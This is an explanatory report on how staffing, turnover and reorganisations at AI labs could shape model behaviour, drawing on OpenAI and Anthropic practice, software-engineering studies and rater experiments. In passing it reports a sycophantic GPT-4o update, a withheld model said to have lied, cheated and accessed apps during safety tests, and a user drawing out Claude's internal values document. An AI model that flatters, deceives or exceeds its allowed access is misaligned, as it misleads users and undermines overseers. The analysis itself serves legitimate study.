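# How hiring, staffing and turnover in AI labs affect the behaviour of their models

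## The people and steps that shape a model's behaviour

A large language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, then train the model further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. What a released model writes and which requests it refuses depend partly on the text it learned from and partly on choices people make afterwards. Some people write down how the model should act. Others judge its answers, use those judgments to train it, test it or decide whether to release it. A few of these people are senior researchers and lawyers, and a great many are contractors paid by the hour.

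"Staff changes" can refer to changes in staffing, turnover or reorganisations, and each can happen without the others. Staffing is the number of people doing a given job at a given time, and their skills. Turnover is the rate at which people leave that job and others replace them. A reorganisation changes which team does the job, or whom that team reports to, whether or not anyone leaves. For example, if a team of ten testers loses five people in a year and hires five equally skilled ones, turnover is high but staffing is unchanged. If management instead moves the same ten testers from a safety division to a product division, staffing and turnover stay the same, but a different manager now decides what happens when the testers object.

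### Rules, ratings and rewards

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a detailed public account of how these jobs fit together, setting out in order the steps the company used to train and review its models at the time. OpenAI was describing itself a week after an embarrassment, and some details have probably changed since.

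Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores combine several reward signals, which may track whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

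OpenAI stresses that a model's behaviour is shaped by the choice of signals and their relative weighting. As an invented example, suppose a blunt answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight and popularity 20%, the blunt answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. If accuracy carries only 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.60. The model then learns to flatter because the weighting changed, even though the raters' judgements and the rules stayed the same.

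Specialist researchers and engineers make such choices. OpenAI's *Agent Post-Training, Personality*, a job advertisement online in September 2026 with a salary of $380,000 to $500,000, describes a team that builds training data, automated graders and reward signals. Its members turn loose impressions of what makes a model good to work with into tests and training. They work with product teams, outside experts and the colleagues who run the earlier stages of training.

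The behaviour rules, the written statement of how a model should act, come from a wider group. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal and communications give input before a cross-functional group approves an update. If that description is accurate, one author's resignation should rarely alter the rules. The description omits how much influence each contributor has, and a reorganisation could shift that influence without anyone leaving.

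Raters, whose judgments of answers become training data, are often contractors. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the replies, partly to make the model less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear). Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. In a follow-up, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) cites an internal document showing that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Some of them only check the work of others, and employers dismiss people who let an AI do their rating. One anonymous contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, admitted to choosing the worst answer on purpose, but doubted that it made much difference with hundreds of others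 rating as well. That doubt seems reasonable, because a single rater has little influence. A change in whom the company recruits, or in the instructions all raters follow, could have a much larger effect.

Turnover among contractors can be very fast, and they may not know which model their judgments help train. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature whose title means roughly "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows Katya, an out-of-work content marketer. She joined a project run by Mercor, a firm that supplies training data to AI developers. Several hundred people there were writing sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for what made an answer ideal. Managers spoke only of "the client", so Katya never learned whose model she was training. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced its cancellation.

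### Prompts, filters and refusals

A company can also steer a model without retraining it by changing the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation. Claude illustrates how this differs from instilling rules through training. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about Claude's values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was part of Claude's training. The official version, which Anthropic calls a constitution, is more than 35,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which a model reads text), over ten times the length of the published Opus 4.5 prompt. Deleting a line of the prompt could change Claude's next conversation, but deleting a line of the constitution would not change the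 existing model.

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) distinguish safeguards inside the model from separate automated filters that stop text before it reaches the user. No employee reads the text as it is filtered, but contract and gig workers help to train the filters.

A refusal is a response in which a model declines all or part of a request. A response that answers half the question and skips the rest also counts. Refusals can come from any of these layers, including post-training, the system prompt or a filter, and a user who sees only an apology cannot easily tell which. Companies do not always want a rise in refusals. OpenAI's Model Spec separates hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. A hard rule covers help with making a bomb but not a business plan for a tobacco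 company, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model dwells on the need for an ethical justification before helping with the plan.

### Tests and the decision to launch

Before release, a candidate model goes through a launch review. In OpenAI's 2025 description, automated tests on prepared sets of questions measure mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Internal experts then spend long sessions with the model, called "vibe checks". These testers are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well and also rely on taste. The company also tests for harmful answers. For the most capable models, it checks whether the release could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and red teams inside and outside the company try to provoke bad behaviour. Finally, the company gives a small number of users the new version in an A/B test and looks at their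 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use.

Some of these checks had more influence over launches than others. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Results on deception and hallucination (confident false statements) served more to track progress. The vibe checks were closer to advice, and OpenAI launched the April update although some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off. The company has since promised to treat behaviour problems like these as grounds for stopping a launch. The effect of losing a good tester therefore depends on whether anyone with authority was acting on the tester's opinion.

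OpenAI used that authority in September 2026. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), and OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards. The decision determined which model the public would use, though it did not change GPT-6.1 Astra itself.

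### Written policy and actual behaviour

A model's "policy" on a subject such as medical advice can mean the rule the company has written or the answers the model gives, and the two do not always match. OpenAI gives four reasons for this. Training may lag behind a change in the Model Spec, can accidentally teach something contrary to the Spec, and cannot cover every situation that real users bring. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then act differently in a new situation. Anthropic, which published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, likewise warns of a gap between intention and reality.

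OpenAI has tried to measure how closely its models follow its Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used models to help write 596 test prompts aimed at 225 specific clauses of the Spec. A grading model scored each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a response counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Part of the rise since GPT-4o is due to OpenAI revising the Spec after it had trained the older models. The figures also give every prompt equal weight, however rare the situation is in practice.

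The gap between the rules and the models' behaviour has not closed since. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its rules around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes the company's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the text and that it is still testing ways to teach the values. Comparing two editions of the rules would therefore show what the company intended and when, but not necessarily how its models behaved. The models' behaviour could also change while the published rules stayed the same, for example if a testing team shrank and missed more of the unintended behaviour that models learn in training.

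### When models write and grade the training data

Models now do much of the work that raters once did. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Constitutional AI method has the model criticise and revise its own responses during training, using written principles, so that the company does not rely on human feedback alone. Anthropic says it also has Claude generate example conversations, write responses in line with the constitution and rank possible responses, all of which can help train later models.

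When a model ranks answers in place of human raters, influence shifts from the raters to the people who write the document it applies and the instructions it follows. One rater among ten thousand contractors has little effect on the average, but a single sentence in either text can affect every ranking. Far fewer people write these texts than rate answers, and a change among them could in principle matter more than the departure of a thousand contractors. Human checks limit the effect. For their compliance test, Guo and Wolfe had at least one researcher review every prompt and scoring guide, and compared the scores produced with the guides to human labels.

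The AI industry still buys a great many human judgments, although each one can now be applied to far more training data. 凤凰网 reports that, according to Mercor, about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and they write detailed grading criteria as part of their work. A growing share of what the industry buys goes towards standards that a machine can apply.

### How soon a staff change could reach users

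A trained model is a large file of numbers that does not change when an employee resigns, so the model keeps behaving as it did before. A resignation can affect users only through what the remaining staff do or fail to do afterwards: the next training run, an edit to the prompt, a change to a filter, or a decision about what to launch. Some of these affect users much sooner than others.

| Route | Delay to expect | Example or basis |
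|---|---|---|
| Edit to the system prompt | Hours | OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt late on Sunday 27 April 2025, the day it concluded that the update was misbehaving |
| Return to an earlier version | About a day | The full withdrawal of that update, which began on the Monday, took around 24 hours |
| Change to a filter | Probably hours for a setting, longer for retraining | Inference: the filter is separate from the model |
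| Decision to launch or withhold | Until the next planned release | GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October 2026 |
| New post-training | Weeks to months | Five major GPT-4o updates in about a year |
| New behaviour rules | Up to about three months, sometimes longer | OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec zero to three months ahead of current behaviour |

Five updates in a year is about one every ten weeks. Releases have come faster since then. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then the Sol and Luna models within a single month. But release dates are a poor guide to training time, because a company can prepare several models in parallel. A researcher who leaves a week before a launch has very likely already finished their work on that model, and the first model made without them may be two or three releases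 away.

How soon a departure affects a model therefore depends on the person's job. If a model's manner changes two days after a post-training researcher resigns, someone has edited a prompt or filter, switched versions, or released a model that was already nearly finished. The researcher's absence from training cannot be the cause. The departure of someone who could veto launches might affect the very next release. When raters or people who write the rules leave, a lag of months is more plausible. The effect may also be gradual, because their old judgments stay in use, and a model can keep learning from the preferences of people who left long ago until someone updates the training data. In OpenAI's job advertisement, the personality team's duties include updating older training data as the company's idea of good behaviour evolves.

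## How staffing could reach a model: theory and studies of other industries

A staffing change at an AI lab can take anywhere from hours to many months to reach a model's users. The effects they notice should depend on how the change works, so replacing the people who write the model's rules should have different effects from overworking the people who run its tests. Five routes seem plausible. In four of them the staffing change alters the model, and in the other a third factor causes both the staffing change and the change in the model.

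### Five routes

New employees can bring different values. Staff have to decide whether a model should write a cruel joke or discuss a disputed medical treatment, and competent people can disagree about this. If a company hires a head of policy who thinks the model refuses too many requests, the written rules, the instructions to raters and the examples of ideal answers may gradually come to reflect that opinion. The average opinion among staff can also shift without anyone being hired or changing their mind. If the employees who most dislike a policy resign first, those who remain will, on average, be more comfortable with it.

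People who leave a lab can take unwritten knowledge with them. A researcher may know that one batch of training examples makes the model refuse chemistry homework, or that an odd line in the system prompt is there to prevent an old fault. Losing the knowledge about that line has no effect until someone edits the prompt. A successor who has never heard of the fault may then delete the line because it looks pointless, and the fault returns.

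A new reporting line can change who is able to stop a launch. The testers' warnings might go to a manager whose bonus depends on shipping on time, or to one who is willing and able to delay the launch.

A company may have too few reviewers for its releases, either because reviewers leave or because it releases twice as many models with the same staff. Hurried reviewers will probably drop the slowest checks first, such as finding out how a model treats a distressed user after three hours of conversation. That takes a person much longer than it takes a computer to run a prepared set of questions.

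Finally, a common cause may affect both staffing and a model's behaviour. Suppose a company decides that its chatbot is too prudish and is losing customers. Management loosens the rules on sexual content, and the person who wrote the old rules resigns in protest. The company would have loosened the rules even if that person had stayed, but an outsider who sees a resignation followed by a more permissive model might conclude that the resignation caused the change.

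| Route | When behaviour should change | Which behaviour | In what direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New values | After the newcomers' first prompt edit, rule change or training run | Subjects on which old and new staff disagree | Towards the newcomers' views |
| Lost knowledge | At irregular intervals, when someone alters work that the leavers understood | Scattered subjects, including faults that the company had already fixed | None in particular: some wrong refusals and some wrong permissions |
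| Changed authority | From the next disputed launch | Faults that testers noticed and reported | Depends on what the new manager wants |
| Overload | During the busiest periods, easing when releases slow down | Faults that take a long time to find | More faults of every kind |
| Common cause | Around the time of the staff change, possibly before it | Subjects that the new strategy concerns | Whatever the strategy calls for |

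The direction of a change is probably the most useful of these clues. If a model becomes more permissive on one subject and otherwise stays the same, the change looks deliberate, which points to new values or a common cause. If a model starts to refuse bread recipes and in the same month starts to help with phishing emails, lost knowledge or overload is more likely. Timing is mostly useful for ruling out explanations. A resignation can't explain a change that came before it, although people sometimes lose their influence long before they leave.

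Some of the routes look the same from outside the company. For example, overload and changed authority both let faults through, and a researcher would need internal records to tell whether a tester had noticed them. The routes can also combine, as when a new strategy prompts resignations and the company then loses knowledge it needed. To separate the routes statistically, a researcher would need to compare the company with others that had no such staff change.

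### The case for stability

A rival hypothesis is that staffing has little effect on a model's behaviour because written rules and automated tests keep it stable when people leave. Large companies expect departures and have good reason not to depend on any one person. A new researcher reads the same rules as their predecessor and trains the model with the same automated graders, and the model has to pass the same tests. If this is right, behaviour should change when someone edits the rules or the tests, but a wave of resignations should make no visible difference.

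AI companies have mechanisms of this kind. OpenAI's compliance test would give a lower score if a new team trained a model to ignore the Model Spec. A model does the grading, so the test doesn't lose its grader when staff leave. Anthropic's long constitution for Claude preserves a good deal of reasoning that would otherwise exist only in people's heads.

The weakness of the hypothesis is that people still have to write the tests and notice when they need replacing. A test finds the faults its author thought of, and it goes out of date as models acquire new abilities and users find new uses for them. People also have to interpret the rules, because no text settles every case. The hypothesis is therefore more believable for the first release after a departure than for much later ones.

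This makes the rival hypothesis hard to test over a short period. If half a team resigns and the model behaves normally for the next six months, the rules and tests may have worked. But losing the team's knowledge would also have no effect in that time if nobody changed the work that the people who left understood.

### A worked example

A made-up example helps to show how the routes through launch review differ. Suppose a new version of a model has a serious fault. Reviewers spot it with probability *p*, and if they do, their warning stops the launch with probability *w*. The company avoids the faulty launch only if both happen, so the faulty version ships with probability 1 − *pw*.

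| Situation (illustrative) | *p* | *w* | Chance that the faulty version ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.8 | 0.9 | 28% |
| Departures halve the chance of spotting the fault | 0.4 | 0.9 | 64% |
| A reorganisation weakens the reviewers' warnings | 0.8 | 0.3 | 76% |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.3 | 88% |

In this example, the reorganisation raises the risk more than the departures do, even though nobody leaves in the reorganisation. That ranking depends on the numbers chosen, because halving *p* has the same effect as halving *w*. Whatever the numbers, a low value of one limits how much raising the other can reduce the risk. If *w* is 0.3, there is a 70% chance of a faulty launch even when reviewers spot every fault. Raising *p* by 0.1 reduces the risk by nine percentage points when *w* is 0.9 but by only three when *w* is 0.3. A company that responds to a bad launch by hiring more testers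 will gain little if its managers were already ignoring the testers it had.

The same formula can describe overload. Suppose that each review session has a one-in-three chance of finding the fault, independently of the others, and that the team has time for four sessions per release. The chance that all four miss the fault is (2/3)⁴, or about 0.2, so *p* is about 0.8, as before. If the company doubles its pace of release, the team has time for only two sessions per release. *p* falls to about 0.56, and with *w* still at 0.9, the chance that a faulty version ships rises from 28% to 50%. The company also launches twice as many versions, so if faults are as common as before, the number of faulty launches per year rises about 3.6-fold.

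If an automated test also catches a share *a* of faults and always blocks the launch when it finds one, the chance of shipping a fault becomes (1 − *a*)(1 − *pw*). With *a* at 0.9, the first three rows of the table fall to 2.8%, 6.4% and 7.6%. The risk is much lower in all three, which supports the case for stability, but the staff changes still more than double it. The faults that get past an automated test may also be the ones that people find hardest to spot.

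Such changes could be very hard to detect from outside the company. Suppose one candidate version in ten has a serious fault and the company releases five a year. Without the automated test, users would meet a faulty release about once every seven years before the reorganisation and about once every two and a half years after it, so two years without one would be unsurprising in either case.

The formula leaves out important differences between testers and between faults. If managers listen to only one tester, that tester's departure lowers both *p* and *w*. Managers may also stop a launch because the model provides a bomb recipe but approve a model that is merely annoying, so *w* can be high for some faults and low for others within the same company.

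### Organisation charts and software faults

AI companies do not publish the records an outsider would need to estimate *p* and *w*. Software engineers have better data, because their tools log who changed which line of code and when. Researchers have used those logs to study how an organisation affects the software it builds.

Long before there was data on the question, *How Do Committees Invent?* (Conway, 1968) argued that organisations inevitably produce designs that copy their own communication structures, a claim now called Conway's law. If two parts of a large system exchange information, the groups that designed them must have agreed on how, and if two groups never had anything to settle, their parts have no connection. A map of the connections between parts will therefore resemble a map of who talks to whom. In one of Conway's examples, a research organisation assigned five people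 to write one compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) and three to write another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

Conway later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the paper for failing to prove its thesis. The objection had some merit, since the evidence is anecdotal and, as Conway concedes in a footnote, the argument may be trivial, depending on what counts as a meaningful negotiation between two groups. But two of his other observations seem relevant to AI companies. The first is that once managers have divided up the work, some designs become impossible because the people who would need to cooperate have no channel for doing so. The second is that the great advances in compilers came when new groups, first a small university team and then independent software firms, entered a field that computer manufacturers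 had dominated. This is an early example of new people changing a product, though the newcomers differed from the manufacturers in many ways besides their values.

Conway's law suggests looking at where a chatbot's components meet. One team may train the model while another maintains the filter. If a reorganisation stops the two teams from talking, the model might learn to answer a question about drug doses while the filter still blocks the answer. The user would see a single product behaving erratically.

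A product can resemble the organisation that made it, as Conway's law predicts, without being any worse for it. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili tested the link to quality separately in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), using Microsoft's Windows Vista. They calculated eight measures of the organisation behind each of 3,404 compiled files, or binaries, which together contained more than 50 million lines of code. Two of the measures count the engineers who had edited the file, one for those still at Microsoft and one for those who had left. The others include how often people edited the file, how far down the hierarchy its main owner sat, and how many departments had each made more than a tenth of the edits.

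The researchers fitted an equation to two thirds of the files and used it to predict which of the rest would be prone to failure in the six months after release. They repeated this with 50 random splits. For comparison, they also made predictions from five more traditional kinds of data. Precision is the share of files marked as failure-prone that really were, and recall is the share of failure-prone files that were marked as such.

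| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of code changed | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between parts | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code that tests exercised | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organisation chart predicted failures better than the bugs the company already knew about, but that doesn't show that the organisation caused the failures. Managers may assign more people and more departments to the parts of a system that are hardest to write, in which case the difficulty of the work would explain both the staffing and the failures. Each of the eight measures improved the prediction, including the count of engineers who had left. But all eight enter one equation together, so the precision and recall figures don't measure how much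 departures contributed.

The Vista study also found that only 33% of Vista's engineers had written code that shipped in the preceding versions, Windows XP or Windows Server 2003, while 61% had a manager who had. So at a large software company, most of the people working on a product can be new to it while their managers remember how the last version was built. If AI companies are similar, losing a layer of experienced managers could matter more than losing the same number of junior researchers.

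If poor communication caused such failures, files whose developers didn't talk to each other should have more bugs. Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues looked for this pattern in 25 large open-source projects (*In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence*, 2021). They used mailing lists and issue trackers to check whether developers who had worked on the same file or related files had communicated. They found no relationship between how well communication matched shared work and either the number of bugs or the amount of rewritten code, even when they allowed for a delay. Developers may have talked in places that aren't archived, and a volunteer project has no director who can overrule a tester. Still, the result is evidence against the simple theory that a reorganisation makes a product worse soon after two teams lose contact.

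In *Exploring the Relationship Between Ownership and Contribution Alignment and Code Technical Debt*, Zabardast, Gonzalez-Huerta and colleagues (2023) took a more direct approach, following the same software components through a reorganisation at a company that makes accounting software. The company split the team responsible for ten components in two and divided the components between the new teams, so some components lost main contributors to the other team. Over three years, the researchers tracked how much of the work on each component came from the team officially responsible for it. They compared this with the component's technical debt (the estimated time needed to repair its known weaknesses) per line of code.

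Before the split, four components had significantly less debt in weeks when the responsible team did more of the work. After the split, three still followed that pattern, but five had more debt in those weeks. Zabardast and colleagues conclude that companies should give teams the components they know best. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is mixed. The study also has no comparison team that stayed whole, so something else that happened at the company in those years could account for the shift.

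### Departures, newcomers and bugs

Software researchers have also studied turnover itself. *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (Rigby, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) explains that when developers leave, a project loses the knowledge behind their decisions. It cites earlier research which found that people who take over abandoned code work more slowly and are more likely to make mistakes. The paper adapts methods from financial risk analysis to estimate how exposed a project is to further losses. Applying this approach to an AI company would mean asking how many datasets, graders and tests only one or two current employees understand.

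*Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Palyart and colleagues, 2015) describes two other schools of thought, both of which hold that turnover can help a team. According to one, the most dissatisfied people are the ones who leave, so the remaining team is better motivated. According to the other, a moderate amount of turnover is best, because a team that never changes ends up with stale and narrow knowledge.

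They tested this on five open-source projects (Angular.JS, Ansible, Jenkins, jQuery and Rails). A newcomer was someone who contributed in the six months before a chosen release but not in the six months before that, and a leaver was someone who did the reverse. For each module, or section of the code, they added up the lines that newcomers and leavers had changed. They identified later bug fixes by hand and checked whether modules with more activity by newcomers or leavers needed more fixes relative to their size.

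In three of the five projects, modules where newcomers had been more active clearly tended to need more fixes. In Jenkins, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation ran from 0.30 to 0.75, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Leavers' activity had no clear relationship with bugs in any project. An earlier study of a company by the software researcher Audris Mockus found the opposite pattern, in which departures harmed quality and newcomers did not. Mockus suggested that the company may have kept newcomers away from important changes. If so, an organisation can limit the damage from turnover by controlling what newcomers work on.

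A simpler explanation for the open-source result may be that bugs accumulate, or come to light, wherever people do a lot of work. In four of the five projects, modules where long-standing contributors had been more active also needed more fixes. Foucault and colleagues tried to separate the effect of newcomers from factors such as a module's size, but their statistical models explained too little to settle the question.

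The result also depends on the software used to extract the data. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!...I did it again*, repeated the analysis with four other tools that read a project's history. They counted the original conclusion as confirmed if newcomers' activity had a clearly positive correlation with bugs in at least three of the five projects. Data from the original tool and one of the replacements met this standard. Data from the other three tools showed such a correlation in only two projects, Angular.JS and Rails.

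The margins between passing and failing were tiny. For Jenkins, the confidence interval began at 0.02 with the replacement tool that passed and at −0.03 with one that failed. One cause of the differing results was that two of the tools recognise code by its file ending, so they missed most of Ansible, where several Python files lack the usual ".py". The finding about leavers was no firmer, since each of the four replacement tools produced a clearly positive correlation between leavers' activity and bugs in at least one project. This study is not a sound basis for concluding that newcomers are a greater risk than departures, or the reverse.

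Hoess and colleagues also repeated a study of team size, and its conclusion held with all four tools. Members of larger teams each produced less in the ten projects they examined. This fits Brooks' law, the observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later. One reason is that the number of pairs who might need to talk grows much faster than the team. A team of 10 has 45 pairs, while a team of 20 has 190. A company with overloaded reviewers therefore can't count on doubling its capacity by doubling the team, especially if the experienced reviewers must stop to train the new ones. The study measured how much code people wrote, though, and reviewers who can test a model separately may lose less to coordination.

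### Reorganisations at hazardous plants

Companies can usually bear the cost of software faults. Companies that run chemical and gas plants have had to take organisational change more seriously, partly because of accidents such as the explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, on 25 September 1998. It killed two workers and left most of Victoria without gas for about two weeks. A flow of warm oil had stopped, and part of the plant had become so cold that its steel turned brittle. When the operators let warm oil back in, the steel cracked and flammable vapour escaped.

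The royal commission that investigated the accident found that the people on duty did not understand this danger, and it blamed their training. In 1992 Esso had also moved the plant's engineers from Longford to Melbourne, about 200 kilometres away. The engineers still worked for the company and the operators could telephone them, but the commission thought the move had deprived the operators of knowledge they used to pick up by working alongside engineers.

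The transfer of Longford's engineers to head office illustrates how a plant can lose unwritten knowledge in a reorganisation even if nobody resigns. If the transfer contributed to the explosion, it did so six years later, and a search of personnel records for departures shortly before the accident would have missed it. One accident isn't enough to estimate how often such transfers are dangerous, however, because many companies have moved engineers to head office without an explosion, and royal commissions don't investigate those cases.

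Safety regulators now ask companies to take precautions when they reorganise, a practice called "management of organisational change". Britain's Health and Safety Executive advises companies with major hazards to assess a reorganisation or a staff cut as carefully as a change to the equipment. The company should work out in advance which safety tasks the change affects, make sure someone competent will still do them, and check afterwards that the new arrangement works. An AI company following this advice before merging its safety team into a product team would list who runs each test and who can delay a launch, then work out how the merger would change both. In the terms of the worked example, it would estimate *p* and *w* for the new organisation before creating it.

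### From code and gas plants to trained models

Of the lessons from other industries, those about launch decisions apply best to AI labs. With a chatbot, as with an operating system, some people look for faults and others decide whether to act on them, and a reorganisation can separate the two groups in much the same way.

When staff leave and their knowledge is lost, a trained model resembles old code in some respects but not in others. Like old code, it stays as it is until someone changes it. But a programmer who inherits abandoned code can at least read it, whereas the numbers that make up a model are largely unreadable. Someone who takes over a model has to work from the training data, the reward settings and the tests, and the only sure way to learn why a batch of examples is there may be to train a model without it. That is expensive, so the successor may leave the batch alone.

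The statistical methods transfer poorly to AI models. Nagappan and colleagues could compare thousands of files within one product, each with its own editors and record of failures. A model has no such parts, and a company releases only a handful of models a year. Researchers could partly make up for this by comparing a model's answers across subjects. If the specialist on self-harm leaves and the specialist on elections stays, lost knowledge should show up mainly in answers about self-harm. This comparison is also imperfect, because training a model on one subject can change its behaviour on others.

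Open-source projects are also an odd comparison for an AI company's permanent staff. In the five that Foucault and colleagues studied, at least 80% of the developers in any period were newcomers or leavers. Contract raters may turn over about as quickly, but a single rater has little influence on a model, unlike a newcomer to an open-source project, who changes the product directly.

The software studies are least helpful on values. Programmers usually agree that a program has crashed, whatever their politics, but raters with opposing politics may well disagree about whether an answer on immigration is fair. A model trained on one group's ratings could therefore answer differently from one trained on the other's.

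## Experiments that vary who rates answers or writes the rules

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked people from different social groups to rate answers from the same pool, then trained separate models on each group's ratings. Only experiments like this change the people while keeping everything else fixed. There are few of them, and they vary either the raters or the written rules.

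### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, which supplies paid research participants. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings in all. The answers came from a small model with no safety filtering. The researchers sometimes told it to answer as a certain kind of person, such as someone empathetic or someone who believes in patriarchy. All the prompts were about gender.

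According to the paper, men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages are differences in odds, so the differences in the share of people who agreed are smaller. If half of the women agreed that an answer was toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of the men agreed. Odds 44% higher would raise a share of 50% to 59%.

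The researchers then trained separate copies of seven openly available models, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on each group's ratings. The two groups in each comparison contributed the same number of ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the copies' answers. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between copies trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 4.7 points. Copies trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower for toxicity than copies trained on men's. All three differences were statistically significant, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.010.

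In each comparison, the group that had judged the original answers more harshly produced the model with the better score. This may be because strict raters reject mediocre answers that lenient raters accept, so the model learns to avoid more of them. If so, part of the effect comes from how generously people use a rating scale, and a company could produce or cancel that part by telling its raters to be stricter.

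The differences also appeared only in the quality that the raters had judged. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness. This would make it easier to trace a change in behaviour back to a change in raters, although a study of this size could easily miss small side effects.

### How solid the group differences are

Two human experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on 50 answers and agreed with them 85% of the time. The 15% disagreement rate is about three times the largest difference between models. Random grading errors should mostly cancel out over many answers, but a consistent bias would not. If GPT-4o-mini happens to grade emotional awareness much as White liberals would, copies trained on other groups' ratings would score lower even if those groups preferred their answers. The results are better evidence that the copies differed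 than that some were more emotionally aware.

People within each group also disagreed a good deal. Agreement about toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A rater's group is therefore a fairly weak predictor of how that person will rate a particular answer.

With so much disagreement, it matters which individuals took part. Only 138 participants were Black, and each rated five answers, so their side of the comparison had at most 690 ratings for emotional awareness. All seven models learned from the same ratings, so if those 138 people were unusual in some way, all seven would pick up the same quirk, and their agreement would look like stronger evidence than it is. The p-values account for variation within and between models, but not for variation in who took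 part. Training two copies of a model on two random samples of liberals would have helped show how far they differed by chance.

An earlier study by Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) did compare real demographic groups with randomly shuffled ones, though its aim was to predict ratings. The real groups gave no better predictions, and the researchers concluded that demographics could not explain how people rate. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reached a different conclusion from the same data on toxic content, using a different method. So it is still unclear how much demographic labels can predict, even for a single dataset.

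The choice of subject and models limits the findings further. Men and women probably disagree more about crude remarks on women than about whether code is well written, so the gender gap might be smaller on other subjects. The models were also weak. Before this training, two of the seven scored about 24% and 25% on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, no better than guessing. A large AI company starts with a far more capable model and combines ratings with many other signals, which could reduce any one group's influence.

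### Who rates and how the ratings are used

Ali and colleagues also varied how they turned ratings into training data. Some of these choices made a much bigger difference than the choice of raters. The table gives the differences between models on scales from 0 to 1, calculated from the study's results.

| What the researchers compared | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings and men's ratings | Toxicity | 0.035 |
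| A five-point scale and a two-point scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| Keeping all ratings and taking a majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| Two training algorithms, DPO and GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 |
| Keeping all ratings and keeping only unanimous ones | Toxicity | 0.203 |
| White participants' ratings and Black participants' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Liberals' ratings and conservatives' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
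| DPO and GRPO | Emotional awareness | 0.055 |

DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people rated higher. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes several answers to a prompt and is trained towards those that score above the group's average.

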